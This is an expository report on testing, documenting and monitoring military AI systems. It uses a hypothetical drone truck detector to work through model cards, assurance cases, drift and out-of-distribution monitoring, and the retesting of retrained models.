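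The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers requires every test strategy to include some of these records, namely data cards, which describe datasets, and model cards, which describe trained models. This requirement has no qualifier, although a reluctant office could read the cards as optional because another paragraph has program managers develop them "as necessary".

### From records to tests

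Data provenance is the record of where each example came from. Testers need it to find leakage, which occurs when information from the test examples gets into training. Suppose the truck detector finds 99 percent of trucks on flights it was trained on and 80 percent on new flights. If 60 percent of the test trucks come from training flights, its score is

0.60 × 99% + 0.40 × 80% = 91.4%

The detector passes a 90 percent requirement that it would fail if tested only on new flights. Testers can look for exact copies by comparing file fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. But the next frame of the same video has a different fingerprint, so testers also need flight numbers and times to remove the overlapping flights and score the detector on the rest.

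Leakage is easy to miss. In a survey of machine-learning research, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Developers can also introduce leakage by starting from a model that another company trained on undisclosed data, which is common with language models.

Records of the conditions under which data were collected show which parts of the domain the data cover, before anyone pays for a test flight. The manual requires test plans to explain how the training and test data differ in origin and in coverage of the expected conditions, and to identify any synthetic data. It suggests two possible measures of a test's adequacy: how similar the test data are to the training data, and whether the test data contain the combinations of conditions found in the field.

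Recorded assumptions can become test cases almost directly. For the truck detector, some of them might be:

| Recorded assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The camera lens is clean | Film trucks through dust, spray and a smeared lens |
| A truck is at least 20 pixels long in the frame | Climb until trucks are smaller than that and note where detection drops |
| Video reaches the software at full quality | Send it over the drone's own radio link |
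| An analyst checks every box | Give one analyst three video feeds at once |

Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, propose a more systematic version. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, produced their slides to support the Department's developmental test office. The test lead completes checklists with the program manager, and the answers produce recommendations for the test plan. Testers test the hardware to its performance limits if the program has defined them, and otherwise run it until it fails. If there is a procedure for replacing the model, an expert reviews it, and otherwise testers ask for a live demonstration. Missing records therefore lead to more testing. In September 2025 MITRE was still looking for programs to try the method, and the slides include no trial results.

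Version records show which version of a system produced a test result. For the detector, a version includes the parameters, the score at which the software draws a box, and any compression for the drone's computer, since changing any of these can change the result. Suppose testers measured version 1.3 in March, the developers retrained it in May, and a unit reported missed trucks in June. The fingerprint of the unit's file would show whether the unit had the version tested in March. If it did, testers could rule out the retraining as the cause and look at the conditions or at the original test.

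Use logs show where the actual use differs from the approved one. If a third of the logged searches come from a unit looking for civilian cars, the test results for trucks don't apply to those searches. Testers can add that use to the next test plan, or the commander can stop it.

### Datasheets for datasets

Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) that every dataset should come with a standard document, as electronic components do. They grouped its questions under seven headings. The Defense Innovation Board had already pointed to an early version in 2019, noting that the Department can be both a creator and a user of datasets. A short datasheet for the hypothetical truck archive might read:

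| Heading | What it covers | Entry for the truck archive |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why and for whom the dataset exists | To train a detector of military trucks for the program office |
| Composition | What the examples are | 60,000 video frames from 80 flights, with boxes around trucks |
| Collection process | How, where and when people gathered them | One desert and one grassland range, April to October; day and twilight; all trucks painted the same green |
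| Preprocessing, cleaning and labeling | What people changed, removed or added | One frame kept per second; blurred frames deleted; contractor drew the boxes |
| Uses | Suitable and unsuitable uses | Truck detection; unsuitable for identifying civilian vehicles |
| Distribution | Who receives the data | The program office and two suppliers |
| Maintenance | Who corrects the data, and until when | Program office; review for retirement after three years |

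Several entries suggest tests. The developers deleted all their blurred frames, but a shaking drone produces such frames, so testers should include some. They should also film trucks of other colors. The distribution entry helps testers avoid leakage, since it shows that both suppliers may have trained on the archive, so neither should be tested on it. The retirement date, one of the items in the board's summary of datasheets, gives the office a reason to check whether armies still use the trucks in the pictures.

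The manual's "data card" covers many of the same topics, including sources, collection, labeling and intended use. It also covers decisions that affect the model's performance, such as deleting the blurred frames.

### Model cards

A model card does the same job for a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues (2019), who proposed the format, used nine headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Entry for the truck detector |
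|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date and type | Version 1.4, retrained in May, compressed for the drone's computer |
| Intended use | Task, users and uses out of scope | Marks trucks for analysts who check every box; not for rain, fog, falling snow or use without an analyst |
| Factors | Conditions that may affect performance | Terrain, season, light, altitude, sensor, concealment |
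| Metrics | How the developers measured performance | Share of trucks found; false boxes per ten minutes |
| Evaluation data | What they tested it on | 12 flights kept out of training, with equal numbers of trucks from each range |
| Training data | What they trained it on | The truck archive (see datasheet) |
| Quantitative analyses | Results, separated by factor | 95% of trucks found in desert, 91% in grassland, 93% overall |
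| Ethical considerations | Possible harms | A false box could endanger civilians if nobody checks it |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results for forest, town, winter, night or netting |

The detector has no test results for fog because fog is outside its domain of use, and the office isn't vouching for it there. Netting is inside the domain, but nobody has tested it, so it belongs near the top of the testers' list. If a card listed both under a single "limitations" entry, readers could easily miss this difference.

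Separating results by factor can also reveal weaknesses that an average would hide, provided the developers choose the right factors. If they omit truck color, the card won't show that the model depends on it.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines datasheets, model cards and test reports into an argument that a system is fit for use. Those documents don't show this by themselves, even when they are accurate. The main claim describes the use that someone wants to approve, such as trained analysts using the truck detector to search daytime desert video. The people writing the case divide this claim into smaller ones, for example that the detector finds enough trucks and that analysts reject enough false boxes, until evidence can support each one directly. They must also explain why the evidence supports each claim, which readers would otherwise have to work out from the separate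 documents.

One of the smaller claims might be that the detector finds at least 90 percent of trucks in the desert by day. The evidence is a test on 25 flights that the developers never had access to, in which version 1.4 found 480 of 500 trucks (96 percent). With 20 trucks per flight and a correlation of 0.2 between trucks on the same flight, the test provides about as much information as 104 independent trucks would, so the 95 percent confidence interval starts just above 90 percent. None of the test flight numbers appear in the training data, and the tested version's fingerprint matches that of the version the unit will receive.

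A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, the flight records might show that all 500 trucks had the same green paint as those in the archive, which the 96 percent score would not reveal. In that case, the detector may have learned to find the paint. Developers could test it on trucks of other colors. If the detector finds those equally well, they can dismiss the defeater. If it doesn't, they must narrow the claim to green trucks or retrain the model.

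The manual similarly requires testers to set out the conditions in which a system could operate and use evidence to explain how it would perform across those conditions. It also has them work with the program manager to get access to the developer's safety and mission assurance documents.

Assurance cases grew out of safety cases in industries such as offshore oil, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers it should have caught. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People justifying a decision they have already made are unlikely to search hard for defeaters, so someone outside the program should do some of the searching.

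### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The Chief Digital and AI Office released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 as a voluntary process for project teams. The main part, the SHIELD assessment, has six activities, from setting a project's foundations to monitoring the finished system. Teams turn broad principles into specific concerns about their project, choose ways to address those concerns and log what they did. For the truck detector, a team might turn "reliable" into the concern that the software will miss trucks in snow, and respond with a winter trial. Testers could then use the log as a list of concerns to check.

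The Department of Defense's testing manual gives the toolkit more weight than its voluntary status suggests. Test strategies must document and demonstrate alignment with the five ethical principles, and the manual refers readers to the toolkit "for specifics". Testers therefore have a binding duty whose details are in a voluntary tool, which the office can revise without amending the manual. This makes the guidance easier to keep current but makes it harder to say exactly what a program has to show. A completed assessment is evidence that a team considered a problem, but test results are still needed to show whether the team solved it.

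### How complete the documents are

Most research on completeness concerns Hugging Face, a public website where developers share models. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67 percent of the site's models had a model card, and the median card was about 238 words. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models had a card in January 2026, though the cards' quality was very uneven.

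Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, had four people check the cards of 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text. About 68 percent of the cards had no information on training data, 96 percent had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99 percent had none on out-of-scope uses. These are some of the entries testers need most. However, the sample came from a group of 1,207 models in which the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99 percent of downloads, so most of the cards belonged to models that hardly anyone uses.

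Other samples show better documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 percent of 100 cards for many types of model described out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reviewed 18 popular cards and found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The samples and scoring rules differ too much to give a single rate, but even in the more favorable samples, about a third of cards lack information that a tester would want.

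The largest count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used an automated tool to extract structured records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The records named datasets for 39 percent of the models and technical limitations for 17 percent. None had an entry for intended use, which conflicts with the hand-checked studies and probably means the tool failed to extract that field. Extraction failures may also explain part of the low figures for other fields. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions, about 0.2 percent, contained more than placeholder text. An office that checks only whether each field is filled in could therefore accept many documents with no useful content.

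Large AI companies also disclose less than testers would need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added new questions and companies, so the drop doesn't measure a change in the same companies' behavior. Testers need records of training data to check for leakage, but training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

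All of these studies cover public models, which are mostly civilian. The Department can require fuller records by contract, but it doesn't appear to have published figures on how complete its own cards are.

### Vendors' data rights

Data rights are the government's permissions to use, copy and share a contractor's technical data and software. They depend on the contract and on who paid for development. The government usually gets narrower rights to software that a company developed at its own expense, and commercial software normally comes with the seller's standard license. The delivery might not include the training data.

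Testers can end up without records they are supposed to have. The Department of Defense's manual makes program managers responsible for securing data rights and access, and testers help shape contracts so that they can obtain a model's architecture, parameters and training settings. But the manual binds only the Department's own staff, so a vendor doesn't have to hand over its training data unless the contract requires it. By the time testers ask, the program office may already have signed that contract.

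Officials at all five agencies studied in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), including the Defense Department, described data ownership and intellectual property rights as a challenge. The Project Maven office had trouble deciding which rights it needed before awarding contracts. Its officials still wanted more training after a two-day meeting with the office's lawyers and contracting staff, though they later wrote more specific terms.

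Weak contracts caused problems for two teams at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials using AI to assess disaster damage couldn't share the model's results with federal and state partners because they hadn't obtained the necessary rights when they awarded the contract. Another team used an existing contract to save time and then couldn't require the vendor to carry out tests after the award.

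GAO's report supports the conclusion that agencies often sign AI contracts without working out the rights they will need, but it doesn't describe a vendor refusing to give testers its training data. GAO examined only 13 acquisitions in depth, four of them in the Defense Department, and they don't represent the government as a whole. Standard contract language might help agencies secure these rights. The Department's 2022 implementation plan called for an acquisition toolkit with clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, but GAO says the toolkit was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

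Testers who can't see the training data can film new trucks after the developers have frozen the model, at a location the vendor has never visited, so that the footage can't have been used in training. But they still can't tell which conditions are missing from the training data, so they will need more flights to search for weaknesses.

### Wrong records and unknown behavior

Even a complete document can be out of date. The manual requires a model card in the test strategy, which a program may write long before the final model exists. If the developers retrain the detector and nobody updates the card, it will still show the old model's scores.

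People also fail to write down things they know. GAO found that FEMA officials had noticed their damage-assessment model did poorly at distinguishing types of dwelling, and that they expected errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor about these limitations but didn't document them, and FEMA extended its use of that vendor for another 12 months. Other FEMA staff using the same contract could have missed the warning. The agency had retired the project by February 2026.

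Testers can check records against the data. For example, they could draw 100 random frames from the truck archive and compare each with its recorded terrain, season and light. If all 100 match, then by the rule of three, probably fewer than about 3 percent of the archive's entries are wrong. This works only for facts that a person can see in the frame or confirm elsewhere.

An accurate model card can still give a misleading impression of how a model will perform on new data. Few of the cards that Kadasi and colleagues studied identified their test data, so the researchers compared the published scores with results on other datasets. They report that about 88 percent of developers overstated their models' performance, but the comparison doesn't show this, because distribution shift would lower scores on different data even if every developer had been honest. They also found only a weak link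 between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

A complete record also cannot establish limits on what a model will do with new inputs. Two truck detectors that differ only in their random seed would have identical datasheets and nearly identical model cards, even if one did far better than the other in snow. A tester could learn from the datasheet that the training data has no images of snow, but would have to test each detector on such images to find out how it performs.

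### Explanations as test evidence

Explainability methods are meant to show which features a model relies on. One common method produces a heat map of the pixels that most affected an answer. Another hides parts of an image and measures how the output changes. If covering a truck's shadow lowers the detector's score from 0.9 to 0.2, while covering its wheels makes no difference, testers have good reason to try the detector on an overcast day.

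Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) demonstrated the benefit with a classifier they deliberately trained badly to tell wolves from huskies. In its training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. When they showed the classifier's answers to 27 students, 10 trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

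The shortcut in that experiment was easy to see once highlighted. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested several explanation methods on shortcuts that users didn't already know about and found them ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A heat map centered on a truck can look reassuring without showing whether the model used the truck's shape, its paint or the texture of the image.

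Some heat maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, which destroyed what it had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same heat map, apparently because they were mostly tracing edges in the image.

The Defense Innovation Board suggested that explainability could be another way to verify a system, but the experiments support a more limited role. Each explanation applies to only one image, so a sensible heat map for a truck in the desert is not evidence about how the model handles a truck in snow. Explanations are most useful for suggesting flaws that testers can then confirm by changing the scene.

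Explanations can also affect how well people catch a system's errors. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions with an AI system's help and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, correct or not. If the truck detector shows analysts a heat map beside each box, testers should run the trial with and without the maps and count how many false boxes the analysts accept each time.

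## Testing and monitoring after fielding

An office approves one version of the truck detector's software for one use, based on evidence from one period. That approval can go out of date when the enemy repaints its trucks, developers update the model, or a unit takes the detector to a new theater. A gradual change in how an enemy hides its vehicles is harder to notice than a move to another continent. It can go unnoticed for months because the screen shows nothing when the detector misses a truck.

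Testing before fielding also misses rare faults present from the start. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense therefore recommends continuing to test after fielding with realistic scenarios, field data and red teams, which are groups assigned to attack a system or make it fail. This testing takes staff and money for as long as the system is in service, can disrupt operations, and creates field data that someone has to protect.

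### Frozen, retrained and continually learning models

If the model is frozen, rerunning last year's test on the same computer should produce the same answers. Repeating the test can reveal a corrupted file or a failing chip, but it can't show whether the detector still works in its current surroundings. Testers need new footage of whatever has changed to check that. If a unit approved for desert and grassland moves into forest, the move adds 162 of the domain's 648 conditions. The desert results still hold as long as the desert, the trucks and the camera are the same. But a new camera puts all the old results in doubt, because it changes every frame the model receives.

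Retraining puts old results in doubt even when nothing outside the software has changed. Adjusting the parameters to find trucks in snow can also alter the model's answers for sand, and regression testing looks for this. Suppose testers run both versions on the same 1,000 stored scenes:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 |

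Accuracy rises from 95.0 to 95.5 percent, which could easily be chance. Two equally good versions that differed on 65 scenes would split them 35 to 30, or more unevenly, over half the time. The 30 scenes that only the old version got right deserve more attention. The office may accept these errors if the scenes have nothing in common, but if 25 of them show trucks under netting, the new version has lost an ability that the unit may depend on.

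After retraining, testers have to cover the old conditions, the new ones that prompted the retraining, and the compressed version of the model on the drone's own computer. They may also need to retest the analysts. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) found that a more accurate model can make people and software perform worse together if the new model makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one.

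Some of this retesting is mandatory for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests after software changes, to check that critical safety features still work. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that a changed model and its data may need to be verified and validated again. Programs will therefore have to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally scale back or shut down after fielding.

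A continually learning model may have no stable version to retest. The Department of Defense says such systems are not yet widespread and describes any test result for one as a snapshot. Its autonomy guidebook warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning replaces nearly all of the original training. Training for rare but important situations is most at risk, because daily use doesn't refresh it.

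A simple example shows how quickly new data can displace a system's original training. Suppose a system stores a running average and gives each new example a weight of 1 percent. After k new examples, the original training accounts for 0.99ᵏ of the average, or about 5 percent after 300 desert scenes. Neural networks lose earlier training less evenly, but a long run of desert frames can similarly overwrite what they learned from a few winter frames.

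Testers therefore have to examine how the system learns as well as how it performs today. They can give copies of it different sequences of scenes, some with decoys an enemy might plant, and compare the results. The office can also let a copy do the learning and put that copy into use only after it passes a test, which amounts to frequent retraining and is slower. Giving up continual learning altogether is also risky, according to the guidebook, because an enemy may exploit a system that always responds the same way.

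### Silent trials and hypothetical cases

Developers can run a new version beside the old one to see how it handles this week's weather, which stored scenes can't show. This practice is often called shadow deployment. Both versions process the same live video, but analysts see only the old version's boxes, and a log records every disagreement. A ten-hour flight sampled once a second produces 36,000 frames. If the versions agree on 98 percent of them, people need to review only the other 720 to see what switching would have changed on that flight.

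As in other differential tests, a truck that both versions miss won't appear in the log. A silent trial also doesn't show how analysts would react to the new boxes. It works poorly for software that steers a vehicle, because if the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the log can't show what the vehicle would have met on the left. A small drone may lack the computing power to run two models, but engineers can replay its recorded video on the ground.

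In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed automatically testing fielded systems on hypothetical cases to check for bias, brittleness and distribution shift. The board listed the idea under the "traceable" principle because nobody can trace all the data used by a system that learns continuously. It thought the test results could provide "a sufficient history of system operation".

A nightly probe of a truck detector that keeps learning might use 500 stored scenes with known answers, including 100 in winter. If the detector gets 92 of the winter scenes right in January and 61 in July, it is losing its ability to detect trucks in winter conditions, and the office can restore an earlier copy before winter. Developers must keep the stored scenes out of the detector's training, or it will learn those particular answers.

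A frozen detector would get the same score every night, however badly it performed in the field. The board's word "sufficient" also seems too strong, because a nightly score doesn't record what the system did that day. The board separately suggested after-action reviews, which cover actual operations, but noted that small systems at the front may lack the storage for the data.

### What the testing manual requires after fielding

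The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers, Manual 5000.101, extends testing into "operations and sustainment", the years in which units use and maintain a system. Testing must keep pace with the model's development. The manual's main requirements for this period leave many details to each program:

| Requirement | What the program has to decide |
|---|---|
| Criteria that trigger new operational or live fire tests after fielding | How large a change has to be |
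| A monitoring plan for changes in the design or environment that may require more testing | What to measure and how often |
| A list of measures to re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change | When to re-evaluate them |
| Timely detection of data drift | Which statistic to use, and what counts as timely |
| Support for automatic alerts and for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode | How poor performance has to be |

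Program managers write the trigger criteria, which determine when testers must return to the range. For the truck detector, useful criteria would be accuracy below 90 percent on checked scenes, a move to untested terrain, or any change to the parameters. A vague rule such as "retest after significant changes" might also satisfy the manual, but people would then argue over what counts as significant while a unit waited for an update.

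Test plans must also explain when and how often developers train the model, what regression tests follow, and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. The manual calls for as much automation as possible and suggests expanding the independent test set over time. It doesn't say whether a unit may keep using a system while a retest is pending. The separate "governable" principle covers turning off a system that misbehaves, but a system with an outdated test record may not visibly misbehave.

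### Comparing live inputs with reference data

A drift monitor compares the data a system is receiving with a reference set, usually the training or test data. It needs no labels, so it can run all the time. A common statistic, widely used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). Developers choose a property of the inputs and sort its values into bins. If pᵢ is the share of reference data in bin i, and qᵢ is the share of live data in the same bin, then

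PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. The truck detector's monitor might use the average brightness of each frame:

| Brightness | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 30% | 10% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 0.08 |
| Bright | 10% | 50% | 0.64 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.94 would call for an investigation. These limits are conventions and ignore sample size. For example, with ten bins and 90 independent live frames, the index averages about 0.1 even when nothing has changed.

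A high value doesn't show that the detector is doing worse. Snow makes frames brighter, but so does flying over sand at noon. A low value doesn't rule out a failure either, because netting over a truck may hide it from the detector without changing the frame's brightness. Monitoring the outputs has similar problems, since a drop by half in the number of boxes per hour may mean that the detector is failing or that the enemy has left.

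While PSI describes a batch of inputs, an out-of-distribution score rates each input separately. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the same class scores zᵢ as an ordinary confidence figure:

E(x) = −ln Σᵢ e^(zᵢ)

A higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Class scores of 14, 11 and 11 give the first class the same 91 percent confidence as scores of 4, 1 and 1, but the energies are about −14.1 and −4.1, respectively. If familiar images usually have energies near −14, the second image is suspicious. Developers use familiar data to choose a threshold, for example one that flags 5 percent of that data.

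Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this score on ImageNet models in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the score ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger about 89 percent of the time when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, and about 76 percent of the time when they were similar. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

A much better monitor would still produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs were rare, just as the truck detector's flags are mostly wrong on a patrol where trucks are rare. If 1 percent of frames are out-of-distribution, and the monitor catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, the share of correct alarms is

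(1% × 95%) / (1% × 95% + 99% × 5%) = 16%

This monitor would raise about 2,100 alarms on the ten-hour flight, and few analysts would keep reading them. Developers would have to reduce the false-flag rate from 5 percent to just under 1 percent for half the alarms to be correct.

The rate of alarms is more informative than a single alarm. In this example, the monitor flags 5.9 percent of all frames. If the drone moves to an area where 20 percent of frames are unfamiliar, the monitor will flag 23 percent, and about 83 percent of those alarms will be correct. An office could ignore individual alarms and investigate when the hourly rate doubles. That would detect a change of season, but it wouldn't help when a munition is about to act on a single unfamiliar frame.

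### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Better engineering can't remove all of these errors. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs and Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones. For any monitor,

share of Q caught ≤ share of P wrongly flagged + TV(P, Q)

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. The bound follows because the inputs that a monitor flags are one such set. Suppose thin haze changes the video so little that the distance is 0.3. A monitor that wrongly flags 5 percent of clear frames can catch at most 35 percent of hazy ones, even if its developers know both distributions perfectly.

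Developers of a monitor for unfamiliar inputs usually have only familiar data. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) point out that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs matter. Fang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several general settings, a method trained only on familiar data cannot approach the best possible performance as it receives more data. These include some settings where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. They also proved that it is possible under stronger assumptions. A program office can reasonably make such assumptions about weather, but they are harder to justify for an enemy who may deliberately look for inputs that the monitor accepts.

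*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), by Li and colleagues, criticizes common methods for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. A model that separates cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Its training gave it no reason to treat airplanes as different. Methods based on uncertainty can also wrongly flag a familiar but ambiguous image, such as a blurred truck. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers don't correct the mismatch between what these methods measure and what they are meant to detect.

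Despite these results, a monitor could still be useful for known hazards. Testers can film fog, smoke and a smeared lens and count how many of those frames the monitor flags, but they can't assume it will do as well on a hazard they haven't filmed.

### Checking outcomes against the truth

The most direct way to find out whether a detector still works is to compare its answers with what was really there. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, testers need about this many labeled cases:

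n = [(z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Setting z_α to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 percent in a one-sided test, and setting z_β to 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 95 to 85 percent,

n = [(1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10]² ≈ 43.4

Testers would therefore need 44 cases. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is slightly inaccurate for so small a sample. An exact calculation shows that raising an alarm at five or more errors in 44 cases would catch the fall 81 percent of the time, with false alarms in nearly 7 percent of checks. Smaller falls take many more cases to detect, about 822 for a fall from 95 to 93 percent.

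Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If testers run a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every week, they have about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year when accuracy doesn't change. A stricter threshold would prevent most of these, but testers would need more cases to detect the same drop in accuracy.

A warehouse could probably label 44 cases in an hour, but labels are scarce in combat because someone has to establish what was on the ground. If patrols can confirm two scenes a week, collecting 44 takes 22 weeks, and winter may be over by then. The Defense Innovation Board warned that there may be no ground truth for some systems that make predictions from a continuous flow of new data.

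Analysts' reviews provide some labels without extra work, but they are a biased sample. Analysts find out how many boxes were wrong, but they don't check the frames without boxes. The share of trucks found could fall by half without any change in the share of boxes that are correct. To measure the misses, people have to search a random sample of all frames. If one frame in 100 contains a truck, they would have to search about 4,400 frames to find 44 trucks. A unit could instead park its own trucks at known locations along the drone's route, though they may not resemble the enemy's.

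Metamorphic testing, which the Department of Defense's AI guidebook lists as a possible test method, doesn't require labeled data. Testers alter an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, if they mirror a video frame, the boxes a detector draws around trucks should move to the mirrored positions. If they don't, the testers know something is wrong, even without knowing where the trucks are. But a detector that finds no trucks at all would also pass, so the method can't replace checks against the trucks' known locations.

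### Retraining underwater target recognition

One documented case of rapid retraining is Project AMMO, run by the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Department's office for adopting commercial technology. The project supports software that recognizes targets from unmanned underwater vehicles, and its early work concerned mines. Latent AI, one of its suppliers, quotes Alex Campbell, DIU's Navy lead, as saying that the models need updating because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from that off Hawaii and because adversaries keep changing their tactics.

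In the fall of 2022, five companies signed agreements to build prototype tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying the models, according to ExecutiveBiz. The Navy used the tools at an exercise a year later. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the time needed to update a model fell by 97 percent, from six months to a few days.

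The 97 percent reduction is consistent with the times, since 3 percent of six months is about five and a half days. *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, from another supplier, Domino Data Lab, says deployment time fell from six months to six days, which matches the 97 percent claim. It also says retraining cycles fell from 12 months to six days, a reduction of about 98 percent. Latent AI says the old process took "up to six months", so six months may have been the slow end of the range. If a typical update took three months, cutting it to six days would be a reduction of 93 percent.

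Part of the old delay had little to do with machine learning. Taylor (2024) reports in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* that DIU's director, Doug Beck, described operators removing software from a Lionfish underwater vehicle and mailing it to engineers, who returned it six months later. Slides by Navy captain Cameron Chen use a different underwater vehicle, the MK 18, as the project's main example, so the published times may not all describe the same process.

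These accounts all rely on the Navy, DIU or the project's suppliers, and no independent measurement appears to be public. They make it credible that the Navy can now deliver a new model in about a week, but they are much weaker evidence of how well that model works. Verdict quotes Commander Eli Ford as saying that developers trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment", which describes their training but gives no test result. Chen's slides include performance validation and monitoring on the vehicle, so testing is part of the process, but the reported times don't show how much of the week it takes. The Navy doesn't appear to have published detection rates for the old and new models on the same seabed.

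Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that the project has since received a follow-on award and is expanding beyond mine countermeasures.

### Update speed and retesting time

When retraining takes only six days, testing can become the slowest part of an update. The smallest pairwise test of the truck detector needs 12 flights, or 12 days at one flight a day. Those flights would take up about 6 percent of the total time if retraining took six months, but two-thirds if it took six days. Filming 299 trucks in each of the 12 conditions would require 72 flights, and the enemy might change its camouflage again before the testers finished.

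Automated tests on stored scenes can run in hours and can show whether the new version has lost an ability. Because the stored scenes come from the old conditions, however, the tests cannot show whether the new version has gained the ability the unit needs. Developers therefore have to set aside some of the new footage for testing, even though it is scarce and they would like to train on all of it.

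Delaying an update to test it can also mean missing trucks. Suppose 100 trucks a day pass under the drones. The old version finds 56 of them, and a sound update would find 90. During a 12-day test, the unit would miss 408 trucks that the update would have found. Now suppose a faulty update would find only 20 trucks a day, and nobody would notice for 30 days. Fielding that update without a test would mean finding 1,080 fewer trucks than the old version would have. On these numbers, skipping the test finds more trucks on average unless the chance of such a fault is above about 27 percent.

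This calculation is reasonable only where missed trucks are the main harm and analysts reject the false detections. If the detector guides a munition, a faulty update could kill civilians, and extra detections wouldn't make up for that. A longer test is then much easier to justify, even if the old version performs poorly in the meantime.

Fast retraining can also spread errors. If developers train on video that the old version labeled, the trucks it missed will enter the new training data as empty ground. An enemy who knows that a unit retrains its model every week could leave decoys for the unit's drones to film. The Defense Innovation Board warned that errors from rapid updates in the field could accumulate across applications unless the Department had sufficient automatic checks on the data and the models.

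An office can shorten the wait by releasing an update in stages. It could run the regression tests on the first day, try the new version silently for two or three more, and then give it to one unit while the test flights continue. This is safer if the unit can return to an earlier version. In the truck example, if the unit noticed the fault and restored the old version after three days instead of 30, it would lose 108 detections instead of 1,080. Skipping the test would then produce more detections on average unless the chance of a fault was above about 79 percent. To notice the fault that quickly, the unit would need to check the detector's results against confirmed sightings from those three days.

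## General-purpose models without a single defined use

An update to the truck detector may change how many trucks it finds, but its only use is still finding trucks. A large language model is a general-purpose model, so people can give it many tasks that its developers didn't specify when they built it. The same model might summarize a report, write computer code and rank possible targets. The "reliable" principle requires explicit, well-defined uses, but users decide how to use a general-purpose model, often after delivery and without telling anyone.

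### Differences from the truck detector

Developers train a large language model on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the model gives every possible next token a score, software uses the scores to pick one, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the model further to make its answers more useful, partly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs that earn a higher reward more likely.

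The program office could describe the truck detector's domain with six factors and 648 conditions. A language model accepts any text, so testers can't start listing factors and conditions until someone names a task. Suppliers also disclose little about their training data, so testers often can't tell which inputs are out-of-distribution.

A frozen detector normally gives the same answer to the same image. A language model often doesn't, because the software picks tokens partly at random. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with the same softmax formula that produces a detector's confidence figures, after dividing each score by a setting called temperature, T:

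pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

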